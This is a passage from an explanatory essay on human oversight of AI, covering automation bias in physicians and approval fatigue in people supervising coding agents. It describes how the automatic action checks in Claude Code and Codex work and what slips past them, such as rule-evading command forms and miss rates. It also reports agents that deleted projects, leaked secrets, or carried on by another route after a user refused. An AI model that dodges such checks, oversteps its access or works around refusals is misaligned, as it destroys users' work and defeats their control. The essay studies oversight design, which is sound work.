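If the benefit of answering first is hard to see when the AI gives good advice, it should be easier to see when the AI fails. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students, with students making up more than a third of the group, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

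Half of the physicians saw the AI's verdict before they heard the sound. The others listened, answered, saw the verdict and could then change their answer. Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the physicians who answered first ended up right 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the verdict first.

The AI was always wrong on those sounds, and the answer-first group accepted its answer on 48% of them. With only two possible answers, they would have done about as well by guessing at random. Their unaided answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, which means they were giving up right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

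It is less certain that answering first did harm. The gap is 1.25 heart sounds out of ten per physician, or 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points because individuals varied so much. Taken alone, the gap could be chance, although the pattern across all four blocks did differ significantly between the groups. But it looks very unlikely that answering first helped much in the last block, where it should have helped most.

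Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians came to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI, since their confidence fell faster than their trust. Given what the instructions had told them, this was reasonable. Suppose a physician classifies 80% of sounds correctly and believes that the AI gets 96% right. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is

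(0.96 × 0.2) / (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) = 86%

A sensible physician would therefore switch to the AI's answer, however carefully they had listened. Making people judge first doesn't help if they then have good reason to believe that the AI's answer is more likely to be right than their own.

The physicians should have been able to detect the fault from the number of disagreements. On the same assumptions, a physician would disagree with a working AI on about two sounds in ten, with an AI that is right only half the time on five, and with one that is always wrong on eight. Yet only six of the 48 physicians reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Software could easily count the disagreements, but only if it has the reviewers' first answers. This may be a better reason to collect those answers than any effect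 on the reviewers' thinking.

### When a first answer is worth the time

A reviewer's first answer is useful if it is reasonably good and the reviewer has a way to resolve a disagreement with the AI. The meal task met both conditions, since about half of the people without AI could find the right ingredient, and a second look at the photograph could resolve a disagreement. The physicians in the heart-sound study could replay the recording, but the AI gave only a verdict, without reasons they could check.

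The physicians looking at skin photographs gave first answers that were too inaccurate to be a useful check on the AI. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time will disagree with a good AI on most cases, so a disagreement is little evidence that the AI is wrong. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes a better arrangement for such tasks, in which the user gives a hypothesis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider. The doctor can then ask what else the rash might be, instead of having to decide whether to trust themselves or the AI.

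People who oversee agents often can't answer first, but they can say beforehand what the result should be. The programmer, for example, could list the folders that must remain after the clean-up. In the invoice case, a user who had just typed "totals only" would be more likely to notice individual invoices in the file. A doctor can't rank 60 patients by hand every morning, but could name the five who seem most worrying before opening the tool's list. The experiments on meals, skin and heart sounds don't show whether these adaptations would work.

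Answering before seeing the AI's output may also take longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when they saw the AI's answer first. That difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six people who hadn't followed the instructions. An extra minute is much easier to justify on a case that takes ten minutes than on an approval prompt that takes fifteen seconds.

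Answering first at 57 extra seconds per scan would add 190 minutes for a radiologist with 200 scans to read. A tool that is wrong on 5% of those scans makes ten errors. If answering first had the same effect as forcing did in the meal experiment, the radiologist would correct about two more of these errors, but would also get nine or ten more scans wrong on which the tool was right. A trained radiologist may do much better than the participants in that experiment, but the hospital should want evidence of this before it gives up three hours of reading time, especially if the last scans of the day would then go unread.

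Showing the AI's answer only on request takes less time, because a reviewer who is sure can skip it. But a reviewer in a hurry can request it immediately, and then the design only adds a click.

### The effort of disagreeing

Requiring a written reason is supposed to make reviewers notice when they don't have one. But if the interface requires a reason only for overrides, it also makes agreeing easier than overriding. Suppose accepting a finding takes two seconds and overriding it takes a minute of typing. A radiologist who doubts 50 findings in a day would need 50 minutes to override them all, but less than two minutes to accept them.

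This discourages vague doubts the most. Such doubts can be worth acting on because, as Buçinca and colleagues point out, pattern matching learned from long experience is an important part of expertise.

Malpractice law may add to the imbalance. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who has heard this may hesitate to record a disagreement, even a correct one.

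Asking reviewers to explain only their overrides also gives the organisation a one-sided record. Managers can read why reviewers rejected the AI's answers and look for bad reasons, but they can't see why reviewers accepted wrong answers.

Explanations for overrides are still useful, because the next clinician needs to know why the report differs from the tool's finding, and the provider can use the explanation to fix the tool. Requiring a reason for every decision would be fairer but much slower. At 30 seconds each, explaining 950 acceptances and 50 overrides would take more than eight hours, compared with 25 minutes for the overrides alone. Asking about one acceptance in twenty, chosen at random, would add about 24 minutes and give managers a similar number of explanations for acceptances and overrides. The interface could also let an override take effect immediately and ask for the reason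 afterwards.

Everett and colleagues required clinicians to either revise or retain their answers, which also balances the effort because neither choice is the default. A stricter version would require reviewers to give a reason only when they replace their own first answer with the AI's, a switch that lowered accuracy in the heart-sound study. With a very accurate tool, that would probably do more harm than good, since most of those changes would be corrections.

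### Warnings for particular cases

With warnings specific to each case, reviewers might not have to slow down on every output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning on 72 physicians with training in AI. As in their earlier trial, the physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. For both groups, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light.

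According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated its confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, although the two trials used different models and comparison groups.

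This is the most encouraging result for any of the designs, but it isn't clear that the warnings made anyone think harder. Physicians may have studied the red cases more closely, or they may have deferred to the light instead of to ChatGPT. If they deferred, they would probably follow the light even when it was wrong. The test also favoured the lights, because the researchers, not the rating models, had written the errors. When ChatGPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 may well rate it as correct, and the other two models may make the same error.

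The traffic light probably had more effect than the general accuracy figure. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of 272 people that compared five ways of telling them how well an AI performs. Telling them how the AI had done on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when it was confident and wrong, but stating its overall accuracy did not. For the CT tool, this might mean replacing "94% accurate" with a line such as "26 of the last 40 findings this small were real bleeds". The hospital would first need to establish the right answer for those 40 scans, which a confidence score doesn't require.

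In *From digital servitude to AI residents*, an opinion article about AI agents in hospitals, Zhai (2026) argues for "cognitive friction at high-risk transitions", which would keep slower steps for the moments when they matter most. A hospital could apply this by asking the radiologist to judge only some scans before seeing the AI's answer. If warnings picked out 20 of the radiologist's 200 scans and the software added ten more at random, answering first on those 30 would take about 29 extra minutes, instead of 190 for all 200. Without the random scans, the radiologist could infer from a request to answer first that the AI's finding was doubtful. The random scans would also give the radiologist an independent look at some of the scans on which the AI was wrong and no warning appeared.

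## What repetition does to approval

The physicians who saw traffic-light warnings had only six cases to diagnose. A programmer who supervises an AI agent may get dozens or hundreds of approval prompts in a day, and may read a screen carefully the sixth time it appears but not at all the two-hundredth time. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in people's attention to approval prompts as they repeat. Despite the name, tiredness is only one of several reasons people stop reading prompts, so rest would only partly fix the problem.

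### Why people stop reading

People respond less to a signal they have encountered many times, an effect psychologists call *habituation*. Security researchers documented it in computer users long before AI agents existed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to repeated security warnings, and that Android users paid little attention to the permissions apps requested and often didn't understand them. One programmer interviewed for the paper worried about an agent's permissions at first, but "stopped caring" once the requests all looked alike.

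Hospitals have had the same problem with software that interrupts doctors to warn of drug interactions or remind them of overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards et al., 2017) analysed about 1.6 million alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in New York. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit would accept 14% when there are four and about 10% when there are five.

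Habituation doesn't fully explain this. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time, though they cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In their own study, clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient, but seeing more patients made no difference. The number of useless alerts clinicians received seems to have mattered more than how long they had been seeing any particular one. If approval prompts for AI agents work similarly, removing unnecessary prompts will help more than redesigning the approval box.

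Real problems are also rare. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and a programmer answers 100 prompts a day, they will meet a dangerous one about every two weeks, after roughly a thousand harmless approvals. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* checked an AI system's work at first, decided it was doing a good job, and stopped checking. Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Visible failures like that can restore attention, but a wrong approval may not cause one. In the experiment that followed the interviews, participants readily identified faulty code when it failed a test, but often missed silent defects and felt confident anyway.

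A visible failure may make people more careful only temporarily. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some said that making a mistake had broken their habit of clicking through alerts, but that such habits tended to return once nothing had gone wrong for a while.

Prompts also interrupt people doing something else. One of these doctors dismissed requests to update a patient's resuscitation plan because they appeared when the doctor had opened the chart for another reason. A programmer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent to work faster. In both cases, clearing the prompt is the quickest way to return to the task.

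Finally, reading the prompt may not help. Most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to build a software project containing a malicious component. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but if the user approves it, a hidden script reads the private key they use to log in to other computers. Reading that prompt carefully does not make the user any safer, and someone who gets many such prompts has good reason to stop reading them. Better prompt content would help with this, but it would not reduce the interruptions.

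*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear down a reviewer with requests or to present a harmful action with a harmless-looking summary.

### The dangerous command

The largest test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. In August 2026 the company announced that, by default, most individual and team plans would stop asking users to approve each action. Instead, an automatic check called auto mode would use a model to block actions that looked destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared this check with human approval.

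A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The automatic check then judged the same commands.

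The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the check had allowed. The rest of this table follows from those figures:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
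| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review whatever the check let through would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the check's 116 misses. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the check would still have let 11% of the harmful actions through.

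Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate didn't change. The testers' decline is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in people who supervise agents. But they were already missing about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, so repetition within a session can explain only a small part of their misses. Shorter sessions or regular breaks would, at best, have brought them back to blocking about 17%.

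The testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work. They may also have failed to understand the command, or understood it and not cared.

### Reasons for doubt

Testers had nothing to lose by approving the deletion of a folder, because the project wasn't theirs, whereas a programmer who does so at work may lose a week's code. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a right answer earned them more money, so programmers would probably block more than 13.6% of such commands in their own projects. But deadlines and months of earlier prompts at work could bring that figure back down.

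Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. That is no reason to suspect a miscount. A more important limitation is that the test used "clearly dangerous" commands, the kind the check is meant to block. An agent can also do harm with a command that looks harmless, as in the earlier case of the invoice file with an unremarkable name. The experiment doesn't show how well the check or the testers would catch such commands, though people would presumably do even worse on them.

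The experiment doesn't measure wrong refusals, so a tester who refused every prompt, or a check that blocked everything, would have got a perfect score. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different testers rather than the same testers as they got tired. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others in some other way, such as working faster.

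People have done much better in other experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions, and people blocked 59.6% of these. Nearly everyone allowed one of the seven, a phone call to the airport, but people blocked 68% of the other six. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw the exact details of each action refused 57% of unsafe requests.

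Several differences could explain the gap between these results and Anthropic's 13.6%. In both of the other experiments, judging requests was the participants' whole job, and bad requests made up 39% of requests in one and half in the other. Yan described each action in plain language, and the sessions took about 11 minutes on average. Anthropic's testers had coding to do and met one bad command among many good ones. A better experiment would vary these conditions one at a time.

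Yan did vary the number of prompts. A second group saw only ten of the 18 actions, including all seven bad ones, because a model had approved the rest. This group blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, so fewer prompts did not visibly help. That may be because 18 prompts are too few to wear anyone down. The result also doesn't show what would happen to someone who gets 18 prompts a day instead of 200.

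### Approving 97% of prompts

Anthropic reports that, outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The company concludes from this that many users approve commands by reflex.

That may well be true, but the 97% approval rate isn't evidence of it. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those ten and approves 99%. Someone who never reads the prompts approves 100%, and someone who catches dangerous commands as often as the testers did approves 99.9%. All three have a higher approval rate than Claude Code's users. Someone who refused 3% of commands at random would match their rate and would usually catch none of the ten.

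Approval rates can also rise because the agent's proposals have improved. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93%. The increase since then could mean that users have become less careful, or that the agent now proposes fewer commands that anyone would want to refuse.

Users would reject plans more often than commands even if they read both equally carefully. A user may reject a safe plan because they would prefer another approach, but they rarely have a reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. People probably do examine plans more closely, because plans are easier to read and appear before the agent has done any work, so the 39% probably reflects both closer attention and users' preferences for other approaches.

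Researchers have studied this problem for longer in hospital alerts. They use the term "override" for when a doctor dismisses a warning and goes ahead, although the action is closer to clicking "approve". *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians dismissed between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Depending on the study, expert assessors considered between 29.4% and 100% of those dismissals appropriate.

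In one teaching hospital, doctors dismissed 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. Most of these dismissals were apparently right, since the hospital's pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of those they reviewed, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. A single combination of blood thinners accounted for almost half of the alerts, so the hospital could do more good by fixing that alert than by telling doctors to be careful.

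Some of the junior doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues could recognise an alert from its title or colour and dismiss it at once. They often felt they did this effectively, and didn't feel fatigued by it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also warns against equating dismissals with fatigue or unsafe care. Anthropic's planted command is much better evidence of careless approval than its 97% figure, because the command had only one right answer.

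### Turning the prompts off

Many users avoid prompts by writing rules that allow certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and that another 43% had rules nearly as broad because they let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. It isn't clear whether these percentages refer to all active users or only to those who had written a rule. Nearly half of active users had largely switched off the protection in the first case, and about a quarter in the second.

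Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and that 62% of users have at least once used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Users who approve fewer actions can still be supervising the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. Supervising this way works only for actions the user can still undo.

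Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found no sign that those who gave agents more freedom compensated with closer checks or more safeguards. Those developers more often approved actions without close review. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. The agents had overwritten or deleted files or leaked secrets, or someone had shown that they could. The user's part in approving actions contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't reveal what the command would do (at least six involved both). One user switched off an agent's protection against deletions so that it could remove some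 duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

We can't tell from these figures how much more dangerous an agent becomes when its prompts are off. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reported accidents, but it is also common. If a quarter of all sessions ran without prompts and prompts prevented no accidents, about a quarter of accidents would still happen in those sessions. This comparison is very rough because the reports cover 13 tools and an earlier period than Anthropic's usage data. People are also more likely to report dramatic losses than small ones, and they don't report accidents that prompts prevented.

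The reports are better evidence about how accidents happen. Faults in the model contributed to 168 accidents and faults in the surrounding software to 218, each more than the user's approvals did. In many of these cases, a more attentive user might not have prevented the harm, because the agent never asked for approval or the prompt gave no sign of danger. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the victims could not recover everything they had lost.

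### How practitioners decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default; some chose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

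These are self-reports, and probably flattering ones. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 22% of respondents consider themselves attentive without claiming to read the requests carefully. Another reason for caution is that some pilots in the earlier study "remembered" cues that had never appeared. Most survey participants also came through professional contacts and online communities, which may attract people with strong views about permissions.

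Still, the practitioners described a sensible way to divide their attention among requests. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% look harder at anything unexpected. Most are more willing to approve an action in an isolated environment, where it can do less damage. In addition, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it administrator rights.

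Rationing attention by how a command looks works only if the user can recognise a risky request at a glance. A command that begins with "delete" gets attention, but a Python script that deletes the same files may not. The approach therefore works for honest mistakes that are easy to see, but fails where Zhong and colleagues found prompts uninformative.

Being careful in general doesn't seem to stop developers from approving actions too readily. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Code review and action approval protect against different things, since a command that leaks a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

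Knowing about the danger may not help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Hearing about accidents probably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users may both hear more stories and face more prompts, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. At the least, a warning email to staff looks like a weak remedy.

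Deadlines discourage people from reading what they approve. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours to deliver something, they wouldn't read anything. They would let the agent generate the code, test it and ship it if it worked. Another practitioner had refused several requests when the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and they couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. People have even less reason to read a request if refusing it doesn't appear to change what happens.

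Repetition makes approvals hard to interpret, which is a serious problem for software that learns a user's preferences from them. Someone who allows 50 deletions on a busy afternoon may trust the agent with deletions, or may just want to finish work. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated clicks on "allow" are not enough evidence that the user wants the system to make the same decision for them in future.

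## Rules, plan approval and automatic checks instead of step-by-step approval

Instead of inferring what users want from their clicks, software can ask them for *standing rules*, which are instructions set in advance to allow, ask about or refuse a whole class of actions. The programmer whose agent is cleaning up a project might forbid it to delete anything outside the project, let it run the tests without asking, and set no rule for anything else.

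*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common order for applying rules to an agent's actions. Refuse rules come first and override everything else. Allow rules come next, and an action that no rule covers goes to a person. Some newer products put an *automatic check* before the person, usually a second AI model that allows or blocks the action by itself.

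People can also approve a whole plan, confine the agent to an environment where it can do little damage, or undo its work afterwards. These safeguards differ in what the person decides and when:

| Safeguard | What the person decides | When | What can slip past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse rule | What must never happen | Before any task | The same action in a form the rule doesn't match |
| Allow rule | What needs no review | Before any task | A harmful action in a permitted form |
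| Automatic check | How strict it should be, if the person changes the default | Before any task | Harm the check misjudges |
| Approval prompt | Whether this action may run | Just before it runs | Anything the person doesn't read or understand |
| Plan approval | Whether the approach is right | Before the work starts | A bad step the plan doesn't mention |
| Confined environment | What the agent can reach | Before the work starts | Damage inside the boundary |
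| Undo | Whether to keep the result | Afterwards | Damage that nobody notices in time, or that can't be reversed |

### What gets past a rule

Many rules match the text of a command, so a slightly different command can escape them. In Anthropic's example for Claude Code, a rule to ask before any command that begins with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository, doesn't match a push that begins with "git -C" and a folder name. Rules that allow commands can also match too much, so a rule that permits a harmless script may also permit running it with an option that deletes files.

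A rule about consequences, such as "never delete anything", doesn't depend on wording, but software has to work out which actions have that consequence. In Yan's prototype, a language model did this by reading each tool's description. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each type of action, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

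According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, each click on "always allow" widens an agent's permissions, and only two of 21 agent products had any way to narrow them again.

### Plans, boundaries and undo

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a mode in which Claude Code reads files and writes a plan without editing the source code. The user can edit the plan, ask for changes or approve it. The approval option the user picks also determines how the rest of the task is supervised. One option leaves later actions to the automatic check, and another prompts the user for every edit.

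Users seem to examine plans more closely than individual commands, but even after they approve a sensible plan to "remove unused files", the agent can misjudge which files are unused. To protect the folder that has no backup, the plan would have to name it.

A confined environment, or *sandbox*, removes the need to predict which step will go wrong. Huang and Zhou describe nested limits on the program itself, the files and networks it can reach, its use of outside services and its spending. These limits hold whatever the agent is trying to do, but an agent confined to a project can still delete it. In Claude Code, the agent can also retry a command outside the sandbox, subject to its other permissions, unless the user turns this off.

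Undo lets users decide after they see the result. Claude Code lets most edits inside a project run without a check, partly because programmers can review them with version control, which stores earlier versions of files. But version control can restore only what someone has saved to it. So if a command would discard any unsaved changes, Claude Code first looks for them and passes what it finds to the automatic check.

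For multi-step tasks, Huang and Zhou borrow an idea from distributed computing and pair each step with an action that compensates for it. An agent that books a hotel and then can't find a flight would cancel the hotel, though the traveller may still owe a cancellation fee.

Yan suggests that reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels them. Claude Code uses a countdown with the opposite default. If the agent tries to delete something like the user's whole home folder, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal and blocks the deletion if the user doesn't approve it within two minutes. On the ten-level scale of automation, Yan's countdown is at level 6 and Claude Code's is at level 5. Both defaults seem right, because a mistaken calendar entry is easy to remove, while a deleted home folder may be impossible to recover.

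### The automatic check in Claude Code

When auto mode is on, Claude Code applies the user's own rules first, with a few exceptions. It suspends very broad allow rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let commands bypass the automatic check. Most file reads and project edits don't need the check, but nearly everything else goes through it.

By default, the check blocks actions such as running code downloaded from the internet, releasing changes to a live system, granting access rights, and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It allows the agent to read web pages and install packages the project already lists.

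The user can clear most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. Anthropic explains that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. Likewise, the agent couldn't delete the programmer's folder after a general request to tidy up, but could if the programmer had named it.

The check is designed never to approve one category of action, sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. They can add their own absolute rules to the list, but replacing the list discards the built-in rule.

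When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users can't change these limits. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that an unattended run, where there is no user to ask, would end after reaching either limit, but according to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

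A limit on attempts matters because even a good check will eventually miss something. If a check missed 17% of dangerous attempts and each attempt were independent, an agent that made three would get at least one through 43% of the time. Real attempts are probably less independent, since a check that blocks a deletion once is likely to block it again.

The 17% comes from a test that Anthropic published in March. The check uses a fast filter to flag anything suspicious, then a slower stage to reason about what the filter flagged.

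| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' sessions, but the second comes from only 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. A newer model now runs the check by default, and its rates may differ.

Even a 0.4% error rate makes a count of blocks hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work". But if the 0.4% rate applied there, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions would include a block even if every action were harmless.

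### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of supervision in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and included only those whose account holders had agreed to let it use their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

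These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions get flagged. In a made-up example, each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63, the rate is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the rate is 2.4%. They might flag more auto mode sessions because a blocked command can trigger a flag even when nothing bad happens. The percentages would then match Anthropic's even though the two modes were equally harmful. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Differences in flagging could also make auto mode's benefit look smaller than it is.

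Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode didn't become the default until August. In March, Anthropic had warned them not to use auto mode in place of careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. If they followed that advice, the sessions most able to damage a live system were disproportionately run in manual mode. But auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, which gives it more opportunities to do harm.

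The grading may also favour auto mode. A user in manual mode might understand a risky request and approve it, but Anthropic doesn't explain whether the grader counted that approval as asking for the action. In auto mode, the same user would often have had to name the action before the check allowed it, so any resulting harm would look like something the user had requested.

To find out whether the check causes the difference, Anthropic could randomly assign auto mode among users who volunteer and grade a random sample of all their sessions. The experiment with 1,053 testers avoids the problem of flagged sessions, but it tested only clearly dangerous commands. For now, the field data moderately support the view that auto mode is no worse than the approvals people give in practice, but they are weak evidence that it cuts serious harm by more than half. Anthropic's report that auto mode users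 complete about 25% more code changes doesn't show that the mode is the cause either, because busier programmers may be more likely to adopt it.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more heavily on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with network access off and, on a user's own computer, can usually touch only the current workspace. It must request permission to go beyond these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an option that sends these requests to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user.

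One example covers 10,000 Codex actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. A reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

The table compares the two checks, using details from OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Anthropic's documentation.

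| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What the check reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits |
| What it sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| When it gives up | Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews |
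| What happens then | The user gets prompts again | The agent stops |
| How a user overrules a block | Names the exact action, or leaves auto mode | Approves one retry, which the check can still refuse |

The companies disagree about what information the check should get. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the check to a bad decision. It found that the check performed worse when given both the explanations and the results of earlier actions. But without those results, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the check can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it. OpenAI's reviewer gets the result of the lookup and can read files for missing context, but it also gets the agent's account of what it is doing.

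In OpenAI's tests, the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of artificial examples in which an agent overreached. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 83%, which came from real sessions. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests that employees had approved. That is good evidence that it won't interrupt people much, but weaker evidence that it judges well, because some of those employees may have clicked "approve" without reading.

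The 93% of actions that stay inside the sandbox are also never sent to the reviewing agent, so the user's most important decision is what the sandbox allows. If routine requests keep reaching the reviewer, OpenAI recommends adding small, specific permissions to the sandbox instead of training the reviewer to approve them.

### When people write their own rules

Coding tools mostly serve people who can read a command, but Yan's experiment studied people outside the software industry. Counting the group that wrote standing rules, it had 113 participants, who all supervised the same 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary and seven overreached, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

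People in the rules group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Of the other two groups, one decided on every action, and the other decided only on actions that a model hadn't already allowed.

| | Approve every action | Model check, then person | Own rules, then person |
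|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
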